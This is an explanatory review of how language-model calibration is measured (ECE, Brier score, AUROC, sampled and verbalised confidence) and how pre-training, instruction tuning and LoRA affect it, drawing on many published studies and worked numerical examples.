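# How instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning change the calibration of language models

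## What is calibration in a language model, and how is it measured?

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can read confidence from those probabilities, or they can prompt the model to write its confidence as a percentage. With either number, a person can check only the doubtful answers, and software can pass a question on when confidence is low.

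Developers train a base model on a very large body of general text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this further training is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions and good responses to them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for such training by changing only a small set of added weights. Both can change a model's answers and its confidence, but the two don't necessarily change together. Developers seldom publish how this training affects calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration figures in none.

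Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower than its accuracy.

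To measure calibration, researchers need a confidence score for each answer and a verdict on whether the answer is right. The verdict comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Four benchmarks recur in this literature:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions with four options each, from 57 subjects.
- TriviaQA has trivia questions with short free-form answers, and lists several accepted spellings of an answer.
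- PopQA has short factual questions about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure, so it tests rare knowledge as well as common knowledge.
- GSM8K has school mathematics problems in words, which take several steps and end in a single number.

### Token, verbalised and sampled confidence

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher reads the probabilities of the letters A to D at the point where the answer begins. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with length. Researchers commonly correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Even with this correction, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" receive separate probabilities although they are the same answer.

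Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". Because it needs no access to the model's internals, it is the usual choice for commercial systems, but it is coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 and found that each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

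To measure sampled confidence, researchers ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree in meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a second language model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If seven out of ten replies reduce to "Paris", the sampled confidence in Paris is 0.7. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* instead groups two replies together if each entails the other.

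These readings can disagree for the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the assistant version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 30B on MMLU. The model's expected calibration error (explained below; 0 is perfect) was 0.137 using the probabilities of the answer letters and 0.676 using written percentages. Part of the gap comes from the procedure, because the model gave a written percentage for each of the four options separately, and nothing forced the four to add up to 100. A model that gave every option 93% would also have scored about 0.68, since only one option in four is right.

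Other comparisons found different results. On AfriMMLU, a version of MMLU in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an error of 0.561 for verbalised confidence and 0.429 for token confidence, but almost no difference between the two in English. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the two performed similarly for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, with verbalised confidence often slightly better.

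One likely reason for the conflict is that token confidence depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open assistant models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. They kept each answer, its verbalised confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. Token confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. By this measure, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 combinations, the change of context also reversed whether token or verbalised confidence was better calibrated. A claim that training has hurt a model's calibration therefore means little unless we know which kind of confidence the researchers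 measured and after what prompt.

### Expected calibration error

A test set rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group answers whose confidence is similar. The standard recipe, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used as their main measure, divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. For each bin m, let nₘ be the number of answers in it, accₘ the share of them that are right and confₘ their average confidence. With N answers in all, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

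ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

A plot of accₘ against confₘ is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model lies on its diagonal, and an overconfident one below it.

The number of bins affects ECE. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with confidence 0.72 and gets 31 right, then answers another 50 with confidence 0.78 and gets 44 right. It is overconfident by 0.10 on the first group and underconfident by 0.10 on the second. With ten bins, both groups fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0. With twenty bins, a boundary at 0.75 separates the groups and ECE is 0.10. But with more bins, each bin holds fewer answers, so its measured accuracy is noisier. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance.

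Bins can also hold equal numbers of answers instead of having equal widths. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that equal-sized groups consistently gave less biased estimates. The choice visibly affects results for verbalised confidence, which clusters on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang computed the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU from a single set of replies and got 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-sized groups. If two papers bin differently, that alone could account for a reported improvement of two or three hundredths. The risk is smaller within one study. When Kim and Kang switched estimators, the gap between verbalised and token confidence changed by at most 0.027, compared with an average of 0.287 when they changed the context.

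Papers also differ in which answers they score. Guo and colleagues score only the model's top answer, as does *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options of every MMLU question as separate predictions. For example, if a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, and its top answer is right half the time, its ECE on top answers is 0.20. If the other three options share the remaining cases equally, each is right one time in six, so each probability is too low by about 0.067. Averaged over all four options, the same model's ECE is 0.10.

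### The Brier score and discrimination

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. The score is "strictly proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its true estimate of the probability.

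The Brier score mixes several qualities, and a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, writes it as

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

In the notation used for ECE, with acc for the accuracy over all answers, the terms are

reliability = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (confₘ − accₘ)²

resolution = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · (accₘ − acc)²

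uncertainty = acc · (1 − acc)

Reliability is like ECE but averages the squared gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the absolute gap, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence. It is 0 if the model always gives the same confidence, and it is subtracted, so higher resolution lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy. The three terms give the exact Brier score when all answers in each bin have the same confidence; otherwise, binning leaves a small remainder.

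Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

AUROC = P(conf of right > conf of wrong) + ½ · P(conf of right = conf of wrong)

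Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. Resolution and AUROC often rise together, but *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that resolution ignores direction: a forecaster that gives 0 to everything true and 1 to everything false has the highest possible resolution, even though its AUROC is 0.

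### Three models with 60 right answers

Three imaginary models show how the measures can give different results. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model A gives a confidence of 0.6 every time. Model B gives 0.9 on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right. Model C gives the same answers as B, but its confidence is 0.99 where B's is 0.9 and 0.80 where B's is 0.3.

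| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.295 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.129 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.279 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence would help someone decide which answers to check. Pairing each of B's 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and the two are tied in 750. Counting each tie as half, B's AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. C has the same AUROC because it ranks the answers as B does. C's ECE is the average of a gap of 0.09 on the first 50 questions and a gap of 0.50 on the rest. Its Brier score is worse than A's, although C's confidence helps identify its errors and A's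 does not.

Moving from C to B improves reporting, because the model already separates its stronger answers from its weaker ones and only the probabilities it assigns to them change. Moving from A to B improves discrimination. A model with better knowledge would get more than 60 answers right. If it got 80 right and gave 0.8 every time, its Brier score would be 0.16, almost as good as B's, with no discrimination at all. A fall in the Brier score after fine-tuning can therefore come from better reporting, better discrimination or better knowledge, and separating knowledge from reporting takes further tests.

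### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for poor reporting is temperature scaling, which leaves the model's weights alone. Before a model produces probabilities it computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by one number T:

confidence = maxₖ softmax(z / T)ₖ

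A T above 1 spreads the probabilities more evenly across the answers, and a T below 1 concentrates them on the top answer. The top answer doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers choose the T that gives the highest likelihood to the right answers on a separate set of labelled questions. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. On a set of news articles, the improvement was smaller, from 8.0% to 4.1%.

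A single temperature can correct only a simple distortion, as model C shows. Suppose each question has four options and C spreads the probability left over from its chosen answer evenly across the other three. Lowering 0.99 to 0.90 then takes a T of about 1.7, while lowering 0.80 to 0.30 takes about 9.9, so no single temperature does both. A lookup table that replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level would turn C into B exactly, given enough labelled questions to fill it in. Neither method helps A, because its confidence is the same for every question.

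### The stages of training

A model's confidence is a by-product of its training objective, which changes from stage to stage. In pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Training maximises the log-likelihood of the text, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. The expected log-likelihood is highest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and in practice base models are usually well calibrated.

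Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes next. The data are now pairs of an instruction x and a response y. Alpaca, one of the open sets that Zhu and colleagues used, has 52,000 such pairs, which a GPT model generated. The objective keeps the same form, applied to the response:

maximise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Preference training then uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark which of two responses they prefer, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the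 rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model's.

Many recent models are also trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks, for instance, whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests, and the model receives a reward if so. In the basic form of RLVR, the reward for a right answer is the same whether the model was 55% or 99% confident in it.

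Post-training is all the training a model receives after pre-training, including instruction tuning. The assistant models that companies release, often with "instruct" in their names, have usually been through several post-training steps, and some papers call these models "instruction-tuned". A difference in calibration between a base model and its instruct version therefore reflects the combined effect of all these steps. To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, researchers need a copy of the model saved directly after that step.

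### How LoRA works

LoRA is not a further stage. It is a way to change the weights in any of the stages after pre-training, and it works with the same objectives. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed instead to freeze the original weights and to learn a small correction beside them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices that multiply the signal passing through. For one such matrix W, LoRA uses

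W + (α / r) · B A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the correction, which developers set far below both d and k. The number α scales the correction. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the product BA is also zero, and the model begins fine-tuning with the same outputs, and therefore the same calibration, as the original.

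A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, the setting that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or 0.4% as many. After training, developers can add the correction to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can also keep the correction separate, as an "adapter", and swap it for another. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices at rank 4.

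The low rank restricts which changes to W are possible but does not directly limit their size. That depends on α, the length of training and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In more than 3,000 experiments, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, found that LoRA and its variants were far more sensitive to the learning rate than to their other settings. Their experiments concerned task performance, but the same applies to calibration, so a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning at one learning rate may reflect the choice of rate as much as the method.

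## Are pre-trained models calibrated, and why?

Base models are usually well calibrated on questions that resemble the text they learned to predict, as long as the measurement doesn't depend on how they word an answer. Early studies handled wording in different ways, which probably explains some of their disagreement.

### Early evidence

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and picking the most plausible continuation of a described situation. On test data from the same source as the training data, ECE was between 0.018 and 0.027. On data from other sources, it rose to between 0.036 and 0.126. Pre-training made the largest difference on the hardest of these sets, HellaSWAG, where RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.119, compared with 0.404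 for a small network without pre-training.

Desai and Durrett fine-tuned both BERT and RoBERTa on each task before testing them, so these were not base models in the sense used here. Low calibration error on familiar data was also not unique to pre-trained models. On the first task, the small network without pre-training had an error of 0.010, lower than either BERT or RoBERTa.

The same year, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know* (2020) reached a less favourable conclusion about question answering. T5, one of the strongest models of the time, gave candidate answers probabilities far from their chances of being right. Calibration improved when the researchers phrased each answer in several ways, which suggests that part of the error came from how the answers were worded.

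Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, removed the problem of wording by listing the possible answers in the prompt with letter labels, so that the model had to produce only a letter. They tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion weights on MMLU, BIG-bench (a large and varied collection of tasks) and several harder sets. The largest model was well calibrated on nearly all of them. Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and also when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG-bench tasks, they found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

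Calibration depended heavily on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not fix this. Choosing "none of the above" requires a model to judge whether each of the other options is right, rather than only compare them. The models did better when the prompt proposed one answer and asked whether it was true or false. In that format, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

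The models were worse at judging answers they produced themselves. Without solved examples, they were poorly calibrated and gave most of their own answers a probability near 50% of being true. Adding examples made their calibration reasonable. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, graded them, and fine-tuned the model with an extra output that estimated the share of correct answers. The estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but mostly too low on other kinds of task. On a task of guessing the last word of a passage, AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.853 when the training data included that task. The models evidently held some information about what they could answer, but a predictor trained on one kind of question did not reliably extract it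 on another.

### How calibration develops during pre-training

All these studies tested finished models. To see how calibration develops, Zhu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open research models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order and saved copies along the way. Zhu and colleagues tested the final model at every size, as well as copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from step 256 to the last step, 143,000.

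They gave the models three tasks. The first was the pre-training task, predicting the next token at a random position in a text. The second was predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, which tests factual knowledge. The third was MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt.

On next-token prediction, ECE was below 0.1 at every model size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. As the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained, ECE fell early and stayed low, while accuracy kept rising until the end. A model can therefore be well calibrated long before it has learned most of what it will learn. On names, model size and training time both had a stronger effect. Before step 1,000, the model got almost no names right, however confident it was.

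The MMLU results are harder to interpret because accuracy stayed only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, at every model size and throughout training. ECE still fell steadily as size increased. It also fell during training, apart from a rise at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest this rise may be a sign of overfitting, but a single checkpoint is weak evidence for that.

Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models' confidence moved into a lower and narrower range, and they suggest that these models are more aware of what they can't do. A simpler explanation is that flatter probabilities are enough to lower ECE, since a model that guesses among four options is calibrated if it gives its top option about 25%. Such a model would resemble Model A from the earlier example, which is calibrated but whose confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC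 clearly above 0.5 would be evidence of such awareness, but the study did not measure discrimination. Calibration also improved steadily with size in three other model families, while the original LLaMA models had outliers.

More training doesn't always improve calibration, even on next-token prediction. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, trained GPT-2 models for 3,000 steps on a small set of Wikipedia articles, from five random starting points. Between the first and second halves of training, average ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058 as the models became more confident. On news articles, which were not in the training data, it rose from 0.033 to 0.040. The rise appeared in all five runs, but on the Wikipedia text it was less than 0.001, much smaller than the differences that matter in most of this literature.

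### Why log loss rewards calibration

The usual explanation begins with the training objective. The log loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so pre-training minimises it. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out the standard identity. If P is the true distribution of the text and π the model's, then

average log loss = constant + KL(P ‖ π)

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so a model with the lowest possible loss would be perfectly calibrated on text like its training data.

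But real models don't reach the lowest possible loss. The identity also concerns tokens, whereas a user wants to know whether an answer is right, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues address both problems with an argument that requires only that the model has made all the improvements that were easy to learn. Their argument applies to sampled confidence, which counts all wordings of an answer together.

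Take all the questions on which a model has a sampled confidence of 0.7 in its most common answer, and suppose it is right on only 60% of them. Its loss on those questions would fall if it gave that answer less probability. The correction is simple. Multiply the probability of every wording of the answer by eᵗ, with t below 0, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. If c is the confidence and a the accuracy at that confidence, the average loss changes by

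log(1 − c + c · eᵗ) − a · t

With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best choice is t ≈ −0.44, which lowers the confidence to exactly 0.6 and the average loss by about 0.023. In general, the slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a, so a small negative t lowers the loss when confidence exceeds accuracy, and a small positive t lowers it when accuracy exceeds confidence. When the two are equal, the slope is 0, and t = 0 minimizes the loss because the curve is convex.

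Nakkiran and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that a model's sampled confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind, with a separate t for each level of confidence, lowers its expected log loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if such corrections could lower its loss only slightly.

The next step is to assume that pre-training has already taught the model any simple adjustment that would lower the loss. Earlier work partly supports this with a proof for a simpler setting, in which training finds the best network among those slightly larger than the adjustment needs. There is no proof for language models as developers train them.

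The assumption also helps explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident, even though they too were trained with log loss. As Nakkiran and colleagues point out, developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate, and often keep training after the loss on unseen images has started to rise. At that point a simple correction of confidence would lower the loss, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect calibration.

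The remaining step is to say when the correction is easy to learn. This is less obvious than it looks, because a language model can't adjust the probability of an answer directly. It writes one token at a time, so it must change the probability of each token according to where the reply is heading. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability of a token is proportional to

old probability × (1 + (eᵗ − 1) · g)

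where g is the chance that the reply will end up giving the model's most common answer if it continues with that token. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.7 in Paris and needs to lower it to 0.6. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1, and after rescaling the token's probability falls by a seventh. If the first token is "Lyon", g is 0 and its probability rises by a third. If the reply opens with "The", which leaves the answer undecided, g is still about 0.7 and the probability of "The" doesn't change. The correction then takes place later, at the token that names the city.

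So a model that can already estimate g needs very little extra machinery to correct its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a network could represent the correction with this small addition, but it remains a conjecture that training would find it. For practical tests, they simplify the condition further and consider only the moment before the first token. They predict that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

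Strictly, the argument applies only to the data a model was trained on, and no base model is trained on trivia questions alone. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pre-training data are broad enough for the model to behave as if it had been. They expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the most frequent answer in ordinary text is often wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found their large models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but they listed the answer options in the prompt, so their result doesn't directly contradict this expectation.

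### Tests on base and instruct models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations. They used base and instruct versions of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA, OpenMathInstruct-2 and SimpleQA. OpenMathInstruct-2 consists mostly of competition-level mathematics, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that its makers selected because they were hard for GPT models.

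Each prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles. The model answered with a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, where it wrote out its reasoning before the answer. The team used chains of thought only for mathematics. They computed sampled confidence from 50 replies to each question and graded the most common answer. They measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE that replaces the bins with a moving average.

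Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on both mathematics and trivia when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration differed little between the two styles, as one would expect if calibration depends on an answer's meaning and not its wording.

With a chain of thought, the same base models became underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but often made up only a modest share of the replies. If 30 of 50 replies agree, for example, confidence is 0.6, although their answer is nearly certain to be correct. A single reply picked at random would be right about 60% of the time, so 0.6 is too low only as the confidence in the most common answer. The theory allows for this failure because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem can't usually predict its final answer before it begins.

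Many instruct models were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The theory doesn't predict that they will be calibrated, because preference training and RLVR don't use log loss. Instruction tuning does use it, and in a comparison of three related Mistral models, the one trained with instruction tuning alone was much better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO. *SupportCal* (2026) also reports that base models are generally better calibrated than post-trained ones on medical exam questions. It recalibrates a post-trained model without labelled answers, by fitting a temperature that brings the model's confidence closer to that of its base version.

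All four datasets have short final answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that good calibration on such answers does not show whether models are also calibrated on long scientific answers, where each step depends on earlier ones.

### LoRA as a measuring device

The theory depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues used LoRA to measure this. They took five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K question in each of the three styles. They kept only the final answer from each reply, then trained a rank-8 adapter for one pass over these data to produce the answers directly from the questions. For chains of thought, the adapted model had to produce, without reasoning, the answers that the base model would have reached after reasoning.

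They scored each adapter on 2,000 questions that they had kept out of its training:

gap = adapter's log loss − entropy of the base model's answers

The entropy is the lowest loss that any predictor of those answers could achieve, so a gap of 0 means that the adapter predicts them as well as possible. The adapter is trained on the base model's own answers, including the wrong ones, so the test needs no answer key. The researchers used the adapter only to measure the gap, which they then compared with the calibration error of the base model without the adapter.

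Among the 15 combinations of five models and three answer styles, those with a small gap also had a small calibration error. The combinations where both were large were those that used chain of thought, plus the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

This correlation agrees with the theory, but it comes from one dataset and one family of models. Much of it comes from the contrast between chains of thought and direct answers, and anything else about chains of thought that disturbs calibration would produce a similar pattern. The smallest model's sentence answers are stronger evidence, because they had both a large gap and a large error without any written reasoning, but they are only one data point.

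### Does a larger base model have better calibration?

Kadavath et al. and Zhu et al. found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size. Nakkiran et al. found no correlation between a base model's calibration error and its accuracy. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish how much computing power and data they used. Even models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated when they answered directly.

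The most likely reason is that the studies measured different kinds of confidence. The multiple-choice studies used token confidence, which requires the model to understand the format and match what it knows to the right letter. Small base models do this badly, as the Pythia models' near-chance accuracy on MMLU and the benefit of solved examples in the Anthropic experiments also suggest. A larger model can improve on such a test by handling the format better.

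Sampled confidence doesn't require this, because the model answers in its own words. A small model that hasn't learned a date may give a different year in each reply. Its confidence in any one year is then low and matches its low accuracy, as calibration requires.

The next-token results from Pythia fit this explanation, since size mattered little on the task the models were trained on. *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration* (2021) found a similar division in fine-tuned models. Smaller models were often calibrated at least as well as larger ones on familiar data, but larger models tended to be better calibrated on unfamiliar data.

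The explanation is still an inference, because the multiple-choice and sampling studies used different models and error measures, and neither Zhu and colleagues nor Nakkiran and colleagues applied both kinds of confidence to the same base models. Size may also matter indirectly. The 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model could not easily predict its own answers when it had to phrase them as sentences, and its calibration was worse in that setting.

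## What happens to calibration when a model is instruction-tuned?

After instruction tuning, a model's token confidence usually rises more than its accuracy, which makes its calibration worse. The effect ranges from negligible to very large, and verbalised confidence doesn't always change in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model with a released instruct model, which measures the effect of post-training as a whole. Only a few studies instruction-tune a base model without any further post-training.

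### Base and instruct versions of the same model

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of six open-weight models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3) on MMLU to find out whether the training or the chat format caused poor calibration. An instruct model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The researchers tested each instruct model both with this template and with the plain prompt they gave the base model.

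On the plain prompt, the instruct models were on average 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the base models, but their ECE was 0.131 higher. With the chat template, accuracy rose another 1.1 points and ECE rose another 0.027. Most of the increase in ECE therefore appeared without the template. The 0.027 may not be due to the template alone, because the wording of the instruction also differed slightly between the two prompts.

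| | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ECE | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 4B, accuracy | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, ECE | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |

All six models became less well calibrated after instruction tuning, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 4B started with almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), yet on the plain prompt it rose by 0.022 for Llama and 0.322 for Gemma. Model size explains only part of this difference, since ECE rose by 0.051 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.120 for the much larger 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Differences between the developers' training recipes probably matter more.

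These scores appear to cover only the model's top answer to each question, although Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe them as covering all four options. The instruct version of Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.381 and an accuracy of 57% on the plain prompt. At that accuracy, averaging over all four options could not produce a score that high, however the model spread its probabilities. If only top answers count, the model's average confidence was about 0.95.

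The same pattern appears when models answer in their own words. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that instruct versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 were all less well calibrated on TriviaQA than their base versions. It then measured confidence in each instruct model's answers using the base model's token probabilities. ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo 2 7B. Because the answers were the same in both measurements, the extra error came from the instruct model's confidence rather than its answers. The base model's probabilities were still poorly calibrated on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where they reduced the ECE of the Llama model's answers only from 0.453 to 0.246.

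### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models about their confidence directly. They put each of the four MMLU options into the prompt in turn, as the answer to the question, and used three methods:

- They asked whether the answer was correct and read the probability of the token "true".
- They asked for a percentage.
- They asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1.

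On average, the instruct models were worse calibrated than the base models with all three methods. The template's effect was less consistent here. With the true/false question, the template lowered ECE for three of the six instruct models.

The researchers then changed who appeared to have given the answer. In one version, they put the answer in the assistant's turn of the conversation, where the model's replies normally go. In the other, they put it in the user's message. The model hadn't chosen the answer in the assistant's turn, because the researchers placed all four options there, one at a time.

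Moving an answer from the user's message to the assistant's turn was enough to raise the models' confidence in it by 0.158 with the true/false question, 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases. The four options exclude one another, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn.

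The effect went in the same direction on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, although Qwen3 30B showed almost none of it on GSM8K. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, where presenting answers as the model's own raised ECE by 0.077 to 0.113. Language models tend to agree with their users, but that tendency alone would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that an answer's presence in the assistant's turn is evidence that it is correct, because the model would have given a different answer if it had less confidence in this one.

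The wording may also have contributed, because the prompts for percentages and phrases asked about "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's turn and "the answer" otherwise. But *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), an earlier study with a different design, supports the main finding. Models that could see their first answer tended to stick to it, and this tendency almost disappeared when the researchers told them that the answer came from another model of similar size.

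The finding suggests copying the model's answer into a user message and asking for its confidence there, a simple remedy that needs no retraining. The table shows the average ECE over the six models, with every option scored.

| | True/false | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruct model, answer as its own | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruct model, answer as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

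The remedy recovers about half of the lost calibration for the true/false question and most of it for percentages. For phrases, calibration ends up better than the base model's. But much of this improvement may only reflect lower confidence in general. Only one option in four is right, and average confidence was far above that, so almost anything that lowered it would have reduced ECE. With percentages, average confidence fell by 0.181 and ECE by 0.179.

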